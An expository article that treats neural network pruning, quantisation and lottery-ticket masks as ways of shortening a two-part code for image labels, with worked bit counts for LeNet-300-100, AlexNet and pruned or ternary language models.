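# Network compression as two-part coding: pruning, quantisation and distillation as cheaper codes for parameters

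## Two-part codes and the uniform baseline

In a two-part code, the sender transmits a model and then the data, compressed using that model. Statisticians use two-part codes to compare explanations of the same data, because a more elaborate model shortens the second part but lengthens the first. For neural networks, a two-part code turns the vague question of how complicated a network with millions of parameters is into a count of bits.

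Engineers compress networks mostly to save storage. They set some of a network's parameters to zero (pruning), round the others to a few permitted values (quantisation), or train a small network to imitate a large one (distillation). Each method shortens the first part of a two-part code, which describes the network, but the whole message may still be long. To judge its length, we have to compare it with the number of bits the data would take without a network, which is surprisingly small for the standard image datasets.

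### Networks, labels and loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. LeNet-300-100, for example, is a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is the 784 brightness values of a 28 × 28 pixel image. The first layer forms 300 weighted sums of those values, which takes 784 × 300 = 235,200 weights. The second layer forms 100 weighted sums of the first layer's results (30,000 weights), and the third forms 10 sums from those (1,000 weights). A simple nonlinear function acts on the sums between layers, and a last step converts the final ten numbers into probabilities, one for each digit, that add up to 1. The layout of layers and connections is the network's architecture, and training finds the weights.

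Training needs examples with known answers, called labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each labelled from 0 to 9. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the training loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p(y|x) over the training examples, where p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label y for the input x. The loss is zero if every correct label gets probability 1, and it can rise a lot if even one correct label gets a probability near zero.

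### From probabilities to bits

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, describe the transmission problem using two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has the images and their labels. Bob has the same images in the same order, but no labels. Alice wants to send him the labels without error in as few bits as possible. The images don't add to the message length, since Bob already has them.

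Suppose for now that Bob also has a copy of the trained network. Alice and Bob can then compute the same ten probabilities for every image, so Alice can use short codewords for probable labels and long ones for improbable labels.

The exchange rate between probability and length comes from a fact about codes. Bob has to know where one codeword ends and the next begins, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of three symbols with the codewords 0, 10 and 11. The codeword 0 rules out every other codeword that starts with 0, which is half of all bit strings, and 10 and 11 rule out a quarter each. In general a codeword of length L uses up a share 2^(−L), and the shares cannot add up to more than 1 (Kraft's inequality). So codelengths behave just like probabilities. The converse holds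 too: for any probability distribution there is a code that gives an outcome of probability P a codeword of −log₂ P bits, rounded up. Alice can treat the entire list of labels as one outcome, in which case the rounding costs her at most one bit in total, and the literature ignores it. Her message has the length

L(y|x) = − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits,

with one term for each example.

This is the training loss in different units. The loss is an average and uses natural logarithms, so multiplying it by the number of examples and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the total in bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversion. If a network gives probability 0.99 to every correct MNIST label, its average loss is about 0.01, and Alice needs about 870 bits for all 60,000 labels. If the network gave the correct digit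 a probability of only one in a million on one image, she would need about 20 bits for that label alone. Training on the cross-entropy loss is therefore a search for a shorter message, as long as we don't count the bits needed to send the network itself.

### Paying for the network

Bob does not in fact have the weights, and he cannot find them himself, because training needs the labels. A two-part code deals with this in the most literal way. Alice picks some weights θ, sends them using a code that she and Bob fixed beforehand, and then sends the labels using the network with those weights:

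L(two-part) = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ).

The first term is the parameter cost and the second is the data cost.

In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length principle, under which a statistician chooses the hypothesis that minimises the length of the description of the hypothesis plus that of the data given the hypothesis. Any regularity in data permits a shorter description, so the saving measures how much regularity a model has captured. A polynomial of very high degree can pass through every point in a scatter plot, which makes the second part tiny, but its list of coefficients is long. A simpler curve with some error usually gives a smaller sum. Rissanen did not need to assume that any of the candidate models was true. According to Grünwald, the principle has its roots in work by Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin in the 1960s on the shortest programs for producing data,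 and Wallace and Boulton had published a closely related principle in 1968.

Alice and Bob agree in advance on the architecture, the program that decodes bits into weights and labels, and a random seed from which both can generate the same pseudorandom numbers, so none of these counts towards the message length. Blier and Ollivier note that the message can also include training settings, since a few numbers add little to its length. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out that the shared architecture also biases the code. If a large region of possible weights gives nearly the same predictions, Alice can specify those predictions by sending weights at low precision, which takes few bits.

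Alice could hide the labels in the free part of the code if she were allowed to design it after seeing them. Grünwald observes that once a sequence is known, one can always write a code in which that sequence has the codeword "1". Everything free must therefore be fixed before anyone looks at the labels. If Alice tries 1,000 seeds and keeps the best, she must send Bob another 10 bits to identify it. For the same reason, a table of codewords fitted to a particular trained network counts towards the length of the parameter code. Architectures are harder to classify, because researchers have spent years tuning them on these same datasets, and some information about the labels has presumably leaked into the designs. It cannot be many bits, because a layout of layers takes few bits to describe.

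### The uniform code

Alice can also encode the labels without a network. If she treats all K possible labels as equally likely, each label takes log₂ K bits and the list of n labels takes n log₂ K bits. This is the uniform code, which has no parameters and requires no training.

| Dataset | Training labels | Classes | Uniform code | In bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10 | 199 kbits | 25 kB |
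| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 166 kbits | 21 kB |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | 12.8 Mbits | 1.6 MB |

The ImageNet row uses the counts in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which describes the photograph collection used in a yearly image recognition contest. Its classes range from 732 to 1,300 training images each, but a code fitted to the true class frequencies would save less than 0.01 bits per label, so the uniform code is a fair baseline there too.

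A CIFAR-10 photograph takes 24,576 bits in raw form, but its label takes only 3.3. A network can therefore save at most 3.3 bits per label, and Blier and Ollivier add that the expected saving cannot exceed the mutual information between images and labels, which is the number of bits an image provides about its label.

Sending the weights takes far more bits than the uniform code. *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) lists LeNet-300-100 with 266,000 weights and a size of 1,070 kilobytes. Software usually stores a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, so the weights take about 8.5 Mbits, about 43 times the uniform code for MNIST. Even if the network then predicted every label with certainty, Alice would have sent 43 bits for each bit saved. To break even, she would have to send the weights in 0.75 bits each, which would leave no bits for encoding the labels. The ratio is worse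 for larger networks. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with 61 million weights, takes about 1.95 Gbits at 32 bits per weight, roughly 150 times the baseline for its dataset, and would break even at 0.21 bits per weight.

The compression ratio is a codelength divided by the uniform codelength for the same labels. A ratio above 1 means that sending the model and the labels encoded with it takes more bits than the uniform code does. Pruning and quantisation greatly lower the ratio, but in Blier and Ollivier's comparison the compressed networks were still above 1 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

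### Labels that no code can shorten

No code is likely to beat the uniform code by more than a few bits when the labels are random. If each of the n labels is drawn uniformly from the K classes, all Kⁿ possible lists are equally likely. There are 2^m − 1 binary messages shorter than m bits, including the empty one, and each can stand for only one list. If m is n log₂ K, rounded down, minus a whole number δ, then fewer than Kⁿ/2^δ lists can have a message shorter than m bits, so the chance of drawing one of them is below 2^(−δ). For a list as long as MNIST's, the chance of saving more than 21 bits out of 199,316 is less than one in a million.

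The argument, which Blier and Ollivier give in an appendix, holds however the code works. Alice may use the images, which have no relation to the random labels, and any network of any size.

A well-known experiment appears to contradict this. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and trained standard networks on them with standard methods. A small Inception network with 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels, with no retuning of the training. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this is awkward for the classical account of learning because a simple class of models could not have fitted the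 random labels, yet the same networks do well on new images after training on the true labels.

There is no conflict when we count in bits. Once the network fits the random labels perfectly, the data take almost no bits to encode, so by the counting argument the weights must take nearly all of the 166 kbits under any code. Memorising therefore moves the bits from the second part of the message to the first. The network has plenty of room for them, since each of its 1.65 million weights occupies 32 bits in memory and needs to hold only about a tenth of a bit.

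Blier and Ollivier tested training that accounts for the length of the first part. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, once with true labels and once with fake ones. Ordinary training can fit the fake labels. They instead used variational training, which replaces each weight by a bell curve with a mean and a width. It minimises the expected code length of the data plus the KL divergence of these curves from a prior distribution that Bob also knows. (KL divergence is the expected number of extra bits needed to code samples from one distribution with a code built for another.) The divergence serves as the code length of the parameters. A weight adds no bits if its curve matches the prior, and many if its curve is narrow and far from the prior.

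With true labels, the total code length fell below that of the uniform code, and about half of the total was information in the weights. When the labels were fake, the total converged to the length of the uniform code and the weight term went to zero. In effect, the shortest code ignored the images and gave each digit a probability of one tenth.

The experiment used only one architecture on one easy dataset, and it was already clear from the counting argument that the total code length could not be much below the uniform baseline. The experiment does show that gradient training reaches this fallback when the weights count towards the total. However, reaching the uniform code length does not show that the labels have no pattern, since the pattern may take too many bits to express in that particular code. Blier and Ollivier found variational codes inefficient on real labels too.

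### Small files and short messages

Han and colleagues wanted to make networks practical on phones, not to send labels. App stores restricted large downloads, and fetching a 32-bit number from main memory used about 640 picojoules, compared with 0.9 for adding two such numbers. They measured success by dividing the size of the original network by the size of the compressed one, with accuracy unchanged. A "compression rate" of 40 in that literature therefore means that the network is 40 times smaller, whereas a compression ratio of 40 in the sense defined above means that the code is 40 times as long as the uniform baseline.

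The two kinds of compression also differ in how much data the network's size is spread over. A network on a phone is stored once and classifies new pictures for years. Alice has one finite list of labels to send, so the network must save at least as many bits on that list as it takes to describe. Accuracy is also too coarse a measure for her. Two networks can make the same number of mistakes but need very different numbers of bits to encode the labels, if one of them assigns tiny probabilities to the correct labels when it is wrong.

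### Why a codelength is only an upper bound

Alice can use any weights θ in the two-part formula, not only those with the lowest loss. If a rougher version takes 50,000 fewer bits to describe and adds 2,000 bits to the encoded data, she should send that. She and Bob can also choose any code for the weights, provided they agree on it in advance. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a choice of prior. A code that assigns probability α(θ) to the weights θ sends them in −log₂ α(θ) bits. Storing every weight in 32 bits amounts to a prior under which all bit patterns are equally likely, and it has little to recommend it except convenience. Grünwald regards this freedom to choose a code as the weak point of the simple two-part method, since the same hypothesis can have a long description in one code and a short one in another.

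A reported codelength for a set of labels is an upper bound on the length of their shortest description, up to the fixed length of the decoding program. The shortest description may be far shorter. For example, a network with all its parameters at zero gives every label probability 1/K, so encoding the labels takes n log₂ K bits, as it does with the uniform code. If Alice and Bob reserve a one-bit codeword for this network, the total is n log₂ K + 1 bits, so Alice can always keep the compression ratio from rising noticeably above 1, whatever the dataset. The ratio of 43 for LeNet-300-100 comes from encoding its parameters as 32-bit numbers, so we can learn very little from it about handwritten digits.

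The minimum possible code length for an output is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this for every output. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call two-part codes generally suboptimal. One reason is that many different weight settings would work for sending the same labels, and the code reserves a separate message for each. Codes that send no weights avoid this waste.

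A good code does not help if training fails to find weights that the code can describe in few bits. Shaw and colleagues built by hand a network that solved a small algorithmic task, generalised well and had a short description under their code. Standard optimisers did not find this network when they started from random weights and minimised the same codelength.

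## Pruning: encoding which weights remain

Alice doesn't need to send 32 bits for each weight that pruning has set to zero, but she still has to tell Bob where the zeros are. She therefore sends two messages, one giving the positions of the remaining weights (the mask) and the other giving their values. Papers on pruning tend to report the share of weights that remain, which leaves out the bits needed for the mask. For LeNet-300-100, the mask alone takes about half as many bits as the uniform code needs for all the MNIST labels.

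### The cost of the positions

Suppose that k of d weights survive, and that Alice and Bob treat every set of k positions as equally likely. There are (d choose k) such sets. Alice can number them in an agreed order and send the number of the right one, which takes

log₂ (d choose k) ≈ d · H(k/d) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the binary entropy, the average number of bits per weight Alice needs to tell Bob whether each weight was kept or removed when a fraction p is kept. It peaks at 1 bit when p is one half. Alice also has to send k, but that takes under 20 bits here.

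Han and colleagues kept 8% of LeNet-300-100's 266,000 weights, or about 21,280. H(0.08) is about 0.402, so the mask takes 107 kbits, or 5.0 bits per remaining weight. Simpler codes take more bits. A bitmap, with one bit for every weight, takes 266 kbits. A list of absolute positions takes 19 bits per remaining weight, partly because it also encodes an order, which Bob doesn't need.

Han and colleagues used relative indexing, storing each remaining weight's distance from the previous one. Small distances fit in a small field, but a long gap may overflow it. A 3-bit field allows a maximum distance of 8, so a gap of 13 is encoded as a distance of 8 to a filler weight of zero, followed by a distance of 5 to the next remaining weight. The filler requires storing an extra index and value but leaves the network unchanged. For layers like LeNet's, they used 5-bit fields. If 8% of weights remained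 at random positions, about 7% of gaps would overflow such a field.

| Code for the LeNet-300-100 mask | Bits per survivor | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 19 | 404 kbits |
| Bitmap | 12.5 | 266 kbits |
| 5-bit gaps with fillers, random mask | 5.4 | 114 kbits |
| log₂ (d choose k) | 5.0 | 107 kbits |
| Huffman-coded gaps in Han and colleagues' network | 3.7 | 79 kbits |

The last row is below the formula's minimum for a random mask. Huffman coding gives common gaps shorter codewords, but the gaps in a random mask have an entropy of 5.0 bits each, so no code could average 3.7 bits on them. The surviving weights must be clustered. Differences in density between the three layers explain almost none of this, since coding each layer's mask separately removes only a few hundred bits. A more likely cause is that MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image and the border is nearly always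 black, so weights attached to border pixels do nothing. If all survivors were attached to the central 20 × 20 pixels, a random mask within that region would take about 4.0 bits per survivor.

The figure of 3.7 may be slightly too low. Han and colleagues report file sizes larger than the surviving weights alone would need, presumably because of fillers, which could raise the true figure slightly above 4.

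For AlexNet on ImageNet, the mask alone is longer than the uniform code, so Alice would exceed the baseline before sending any weight values. Pruning keeps 11% of the network's 61 million weights, and a random mask of that density takes about 30 Mbits, against 12.8 Mbits for the uniform code. Even at the 3.2 bits per index that Han and colleagues reached with Huffman coding, the positions take over 21 Mbits.

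Masks in large language models seem to have less structure. *Toward Efficient SpMV in Sparse LLMs via Block Extraction and Compressed Storage* (2025) describes the remaining weights in such models as spread fairly evenly. In pruned Llama 2 models, most gaps between remaining weights were below 32 with 70% of the weights removed, below 64 with 80% removed and below 128 with 90% removed. Fields of 5, 6 and 7 bits could store those gaps, but a random mask needs only 2.9, 3.6 and 4.7 bits per remaining weight, so entropy coding would still save about two bits for each one.

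### When removing a weight pays

Removing a weight shortens the parameter cost and usually raises the data cost. When training has converged, the loss is flat to first order, so a small shift δ in one weight raises the average loss by about ½hδ². Here h is the curvature, the second derivative of the average loss with respect to that weight. Pruning shifts the weight from w to zero. Over n examples, and in bits, the data cost therefore rises by about

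n h w² / (2 ln 2).

Removing a weight shortens the total code if the extra bits needed to encode the labels are fewer than the bits saved. The removal saves the bits of the weight's value and shortens the mask by about log₂((1 − p)/p) bits, where p is the fraction of weights kept. At 8% density the mask shrinks by 3.5 bits, so with 6-bit values Alice saves 9.5 bits. On MNIST's 60,000 labels, she should remove the weight if that raises the average loss by less than about 0.00011 nats. With ten times as many labels, the tolerable rise would be ten times smaller.

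As long as more than half of the weights survive, each removal lengthens the mask's code. If Alice uses 4-bit values and prunes only 10% of the weights, the mask takes 0.47 bits per original weight and the remaining values take 3.6, for a total of 4.07. She started with 4 bits per weight, so lightly pruning a coarsely rounded network lengthens the message even if the predictions don't change.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla called ½hw² the saliency of a weight in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989). They trained a network with 2,578 free parameters on about 9,300 handwritten zip code digits, deleted the parameters with the lowest saliency, retrained and repeated. They used squared error, which converts to bits only with an assumption about noise, but the ranking works the same way. They measured complexity by the number of non-zero parameters, which they admitted was inexact. In a two-part code, the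 number of bits a parameter takes depends on how many others survive and how precisely Alice sends it.

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. It would rank weights in the same order as saliency if they all had the same curvature, but they don't. In Le Cun and colleagues' experiment, deleting weights by magnitude raised the error clearly more than deleting them by saliency. Magnitude pruning is still useful. Oliveira, Batista and Seara (2021) found it clearly better than random pruning on MNIST in *On the Compression of Neural Networks Using ℓ0-Norm Regularization and Weight Pruning*, where they also trained networks to have more zeros.

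The saliency formula makes three approximations. It assumes that training has converged, since otherwise the slope of the loss matters too. It assumes that the loss is close to quadratic over the whole distance from w to zero, which is doubtful for large weights. It also assumes that the effects of separate deletions add up, which fails whenever weights interact. For example, if two weights carry the same signal with opposite signs and cancel, the formula gives both a high saliency because deleting either one alone does damage, even though deleting both does none. In Le Cun and colleagues' network, the predicted rise in error matched the actual rise for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the parameters, and was too low after that. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the parameters with almost no change in training or test error.

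Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the interactions between weights. Their method uses the full matrix of second derivatives, 𝐇, and adjusts all the other weights to compensate for each deletion. The predicted rise in loss becomes w²/(2[𝐇⁻¹]_qq) for weight q, which is never more than ½hw² because adjusting the other weights can only lower it. On a nine-weight network that had learned XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on), magnitude, saliency and their method each selected a different weight to delete. Only their method left a network that could still solve the problem, and retraining could not repair the other two. But 𝐇 has d² entries, which is about 70 billion for LeNet-300-100.

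### Coarser masks

Alice can shorten the mask by removing weights in groups. If she divides LeNet-300-100 into blocks of 16 weights and keeps 8% of the blocks, the mask takes a sixteenth as many bits, about 6.7 kbits. If she removes whole neurons instead, she is left with a smaller dense network and needs even fewer bits to describe which weights remain. The order of neurons within a hidden layer doesn't affect the output, so she can renumber the remaining neurons and send only the new widths of the two hidden layers, in about 15 bits.

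A group of sixteen weights may contain only one that matters. Alice then has to keep all sixteen values or use more bits to encode the data.

In *Compression Scaling Laws*, Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) give figures for this trade-off. They trained a language model with 100 million weights to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, using 10 billion tokens of training data. Half of the weights had to be zero throughout. When the zeros could fall anywhere in a weight matrix, the validation loss was 3.224. Requiring exactly 64 zeros in each run of 128 weights gave almost the same loss (3.223). Requiring two zeros in every four weights, a pattern called 2:4 that NVIDIA's chips can speed up, raised the loss to 3.274.

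There are six ways to choose two positions out of four, so a 2:4 mask takes log₂ 6 / 4, or 0.65 bits per weight. A 64:128 mask takes 0.97. On this model, choosing 2:4 over 64:128 shortens the mask by at most 32 Mbits. If the training text takes about as many bits per token as the validation text, it also lengthens the encoded data by about 740 Mbits, more than 20 times the saving. 2:4 is therefore the worse code for the training text, and the reason to use it is speed.

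### Masks over random weights

The values can also take almost no bits to send. Alice and Bob can draw random weights from their shared seed, so Alice sends only a mask marking which ones to keep. All the information about the labels is then in the mask.

The idea grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019. They found that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that, trained on its own from the same starting weights, matches the full network. This doesn't help Alice much, because Bob cannot do the training and she would still have to send the trained values. She needs a subnetwork that performs well with its random weights unchanged, which *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) calls a strong ticket. That paper cites an earlier experiment in which a subnetwork of an untrained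 Wide ResNet-50 matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

The result is less impressive when measured in bits. A Wide ResNet-50 has about 69 million weights, and a mask that keeps 30% of them takes about 61 Mbits to encode, nearly five times the uniform code for the ImageNet labels. For the mask alone to be shorter than this baseline, it would have to keep under 3% of the weights, and at that limit no bits would remain for encoding the labels. For LeNet-300-100 the limit is higher, at about 21%.

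Strong tickets also need a random network larger than the target. *LotteryCodec* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises theorems showing that pruning can approximate any target network if the random one is twice as deep and wider by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the target's size. Each target weight then has several random candidates, and each candidate needs its own entry in the mask. If ten candidates stand in for one weight, and about half survive, the mask takes 10 bits, as many as Alice would have used to send a 10-bit value directly, even though sending the random weights themselves takes no bits.

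Wu and colleagues use such a mask to compress single images. The sender fits a network to one picture, and the receiver regenerates the random weights from the seed and applies the mask. Each mask entry takes at most 1 bit, compared with more than 13 bits for a trained weight in comparable systems. The method outperformed VTM, a strong conventional codec. The file also contains two small trained networks and a compressed grid of numbers that describes the picture.

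A mask taken from a trained network encodes much of what the network learned. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026), a mask kept the largest 25% of a small network's trained weights. Applying this mask to the network's initial random weights gave an accuracy of 0.856, and training the kept weights raised it to 0.963. However, *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) notes that a lottery ticket's mask transfers poorly to a different random initialization unless it is first permuted to match.

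Finding the mask is now the harder part. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of strong tickets as settled and works on extracting them. It builds on edge-popup, an algorithm that freezes the random weights, trains a score for each one and keeps the highest-scoring weights. The search takes a lot of computation, but Alice does it before sending anything, so it adds no bits to the message.

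### The rate-distortion case for zeros

Rate-distortion theory studies how few bits can describe a list of numbers if some error is acceptable. *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Model Compression* (Isik, No and Weissman, 2021) uses it to argue that any optimal compression of a network must include pruning, even if the designer didn't intend it.

They rescale the weights layer by layer and model them as independent draws from a Laplace distribution, whose density (λ/2)e^(−λ|u|) has a sharp peak at zero. This fits the weights of three standard image classifiers better than a Gaussian does. They measure the distortion D as the average absolute error per weight and prove that, for fully connected networks with common activation functions, this error bounds the change in the outputs. By a known result, the minimum rate is R = −log₂(λD) bits per weight, and an optimal code decodes a share λ²D² of the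 weights to exactly zero. The share of zeros at R bits per weight is therefore 2^(−2R).

So an optimal code has 6% zeros at 2 bits per weight and 25% at 1 bit. This supports setting some weights to zero, but only weakly supports heavy pruning. To reach the 92% zeros of LeNet-300-100, the rate would have to fall to 0.06 bits per weight, and the error would be 96% of what Alice would get by setting every weight to zero. LeNet can be pruned this heavily because most of its weights hardly affect the loss. The distortion measure doesn't account for this, since it treats an error in any of a layer's weights as equally important. Isik and colleagues also acknowledge that their independence assumption is a limitation, because real weights are correlated.

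They also built an algorithm on the theory. At each step it sends the position of one large positive and one large negative weight, and the decoder computes the size of the correction from a shared schedule, so one message encodes both positions and values. On ImageNet with 90% of a ResNet-50 pruned, it reached 73.93% accuracy, against 73.90% for the best competing method. But they retrained the network between rounds, which changed the values, so the short list of positions no longer described the final network.

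### Sparsity and precision in language models

If half of the weights survive at random positions, the mask takes 2 bits per surviving weight, which is a ninth of the message with 16-bit values and a third with 4-bit values. Pruning therefore saves a smaller fraction of the message when the values are stored at lower precision. *UnionSparse* (2026) found that position data also took up a growing share in three storage formats for sparse language models as the values went from 16 bits to 8 and 4.

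Frantar and colleagues compared sparsity and quantisation by finding the size of the uncompressed model that would reach the same loss. For a model trained with half its weights at zero, this was 87% of its full size, counting the zeros, and with three quarters at zero it was 62%. For models with 4-bit, 2-bit and 1-bit weights, it was 92%, 70% and 47%. Dividing by the fraction of storage used, they calculate a size gain of 1.74 for 50% sparsity and 2.49 for 75%, but they don't count the bits needed to store the mask. With 16-bit values and an ideally coded mask, the gains drop to about 1.55 and 2.07, compared with their figure of 3.69 for 4-bit weights.

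Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, tested models with at most 200 million weights and found that the multiplier for a sparse and quantised model is close to the product of the separate multipliers, except at 2 bits. If the rule holds for Frantar and colleagues' numbers, 4-bit weights with half of them removed are worth 80% of nominal size and take 3 bits per weight. Dense 2-bit weights are worth more per bit, at 70% of nominal size for 2 bits per weight.

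*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) compares 2:4 sparsity with dense quantisation at equal storage, on two models with 8 billion parameters. The hardware stores a 2-bit index with each remaining weight, so 2:4 sparsity with 8-bit values takes 4 + 1 = 5 bits per original weight, the same as dense 5-bit values. For Gaussian weights, the sparse version has a relative error of 36% and the dense version 5.5%. Storing the remaining weights more precisely doesn't help, because nearly all the error comes from the deleted ones. A better mask code wouldn't help either, because it could save at most 0.35 bits per weight. On both models, 2:4 sparsity did worse than dense quantisation at every storage budget from 9 bits down to 3.1, though the gap narrowed as the budget shrank.

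Retraining reverses much of the damage from pruning. Qin reports perplexity, which is 2 raised to the number of bits per token needed to encode the data, so its base-2 logarithm gives the data codelength per token. Applying 2:4 pruning to an 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B without retraining added about 1.5 bits per token on a standard text. The increase was 0.36 bits for a version retrained on 13 billion tokens and 0.38 for one that Qin retrained on 1 billion. Yet the first version solved 63% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the second solved 31%. Differences in the retraining text may explain part of this gap, but codelength on ordinary text was still a poor guide to what the pruned model could do.

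At very low precision, pruning and rounding start to overlap. Ternary language models allow only the weights −1, 0 and +1, times a shared scale, so rounding a weight to 0 also prunes it. If the three values were equally common, each weight would take log₂ 3, or 1.585, bits. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, counted the zeros in 29 such models and found that they made up 30% to 51.5% of the weights. They store a bitmap of the non-zero weights and then one sign bit for each, which is the two-message code described above. With a share z of zeros, this code takes 2 − z bits per weight, or 1.485 for the sparsest model. The usual format packs five ternary weights into a byte and takes 1.625 bits per weight in practice, more than the bitmap code took on 26 of the models. The bitmap code is larger when zeros are scarce, because it uses a full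 bit for each position however many weights are zero. With 30% zeros it takes 1.70 bits per weight, which entropy-coding the bitmap would reduce to 1.58.

Ternary models also tolerate further pruning better than 16-bit models. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) compared the two under the same fixed pattern of zeros in each group of eight weights. The ternary models lost 0.8 to 3.8 points of average accuracy, depending on size, and the 16-bit models lost 3.0 to 7.7. A plausible reason is that many of the weights the pattern removes from a ternary model were already zero.

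## Quantisation: how many bits each weight needs

Alice can also save bits on the weights she keeps by rounding them, but the labels then need more bits. For a single weight, we can calculate which rounding gives the fewest bits in total.

### The best step for one weight

Suppose that the weight lies in a range of length R and that Alice sends the nearest point on a grid with step s. The grid has R/s points, so the codeword takes log₂(R/s) bits. The rounding error lies between −s/2 and s/2, and if every value in that interval is equally likely, the average squared error is s²/12. As in the pruning calculation, a shift of δ in a weight with curvature h raises the average loss by ½hδ², so rounding raises it by hs²/24. Over n labels, and in bits, the total for this weight is

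log₂(R/s) + n h s² / (24 ln 2).

The first term falls as the step grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when s² = 12/(nh), and the codeword then takes

log₂ R + ½ log₂(nh/12) bits.

For MNIST's 60,000 labels, with h = 1 and R = 1, the best step is 0.014, which gives a grid of 71 points, so the weight takes 6.1 bits. Rounding at the best step adds 0.72 bits to the encoded labels, whatever the values of n, h and R. Storing the weight as a 32-bit number would therefore take about 26 more bits and shorten the encoded labels by at most 0.72 bits.

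Quadrupling the number of labels halves the best step, which justifies one more bit per weight. Quadrupling the curvature or doubling the range also justifies one more bit. A step that is too fine is safer than one that is too coarse, since halving the best step adds 0.46 bits to the total and doubling it adds 1.16.

A weight with very little curvature needs no bits. In the MNIST example, once h is below 0.0002, the best step is wider than the range, so Alice can skip the weight and Bob can use the middle of the range. If the range is centred on zero, Bob sets the weight to zero, which is pruning. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes a similar rule in Radio, a compression method for language models. Radio gives each group of weights ½ log₂(sensitivity × variance / θ) bits, limited to between 0 and 8, and raises θ until the average fits the storage budget. Alice has no storage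 budget, and the number of labels determines her θ.

The formula also works for many weights at once if their rounding errors are independent and average zero, because the interactions between weights then cancel on average. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) sets up the problem this way, with a separate precision for each parameter. But Bob also has to know the step sizes, and sending a separate one for every weight could take more bits than it saves. Sending one per layer adds almost nothing to the message.

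The 266,000 weights of LeNet-300-100 would take 1.6 Mbits at 6.1 bits each, eight times the length of the uniform code. Rounding alone cannot make the network's code shorter than that baseline unless the loss has far less curvature with respect to most of the weights than in this example.

### The classical cost and flat minima

For a model with d parameters, the codewords add up to (d/2) log₂ n bits plus terms that don't grow with n. This is a classical result of Rissanen's, and *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry* explains why it holds. The standard error of an estimate from n data points shrinks as 1/√n, and it makes no sense to send a parameter more precisely than that. The best step in the step calculation also shrinks as 1/√n. If the statistical model is correct, the standard error is 1/√(nh), so the best step is √12, or about 3.5, standard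 errors wide.

For MNIST, ½ log₂ n is 7.9 bits. If every weight took that many, no network with more than about 25,000 weights could beat the uniform code. However, (d/2) log₂ n leaves out the curvature, and a weight with a thousand times less curvature needs five fewer bits. In *Flat Minima* (1997), Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber presented a training algorithm that searches for a large connected region of weights where the error stays nearly constant. Weights in such a region can be sent at low precision. The two argued that networks there are simple in this sense and should overfit less.

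A flatter minimum saves bits unless the range of the weights grows enough to cancel the saving. Many networks use ReLU, a nonlinearity that replaces negative sums with zero. In such a network, we can multiply all the weights into a neuron by 10 and divide all the weights out of it by 10 without changing any prediction. The curvature of the loss with respect to the incoming weights falls by a factor of 100, so the minimum looks flatter in those directions. But the range of those weights is now ten times as wide, so log₂ R + ½ log₂ h doesn't change.

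### Codebooks, entropy coding and lattices

The permitted values don't have to be evenly spaced. Han and colleagues gave each layer a codebook of k shared values and replaced each weight by the index of its nearest value, which takes log₂ k bits. They chose the values by k-means clustering, which minimises the sum of squared distances between the weights and their shared values. Alice has to send the codebook too. If the layer has d weights of b bits each, its size shrinks by a factor of

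d b / (d log₂ k + k b).

Han and colleagues give the example of a 4 × 4 layer, whose 16 weights take 512 bits at 32 bits each. With four shared values, the indices take 32 bits and the codebook takes 128, so the layer shrinks by a factor of 3.2. The codebook is most of the message here, but only a small part of it in a large layer. In the first layer of LeNet-300-100, the codebook of 64 shared values takes 2 kbits, while the indices for the roughly 18,800 weights left after pruning take 113 kbits.

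K-means treats errors in all weights as equally harmful, and its result depends on the initial shared values. Han and colleagues got the best accuracy by starting with evenly spaced values. The alternatives they tried put very few values near the largest weights, which are rare but matter most to the predictions.

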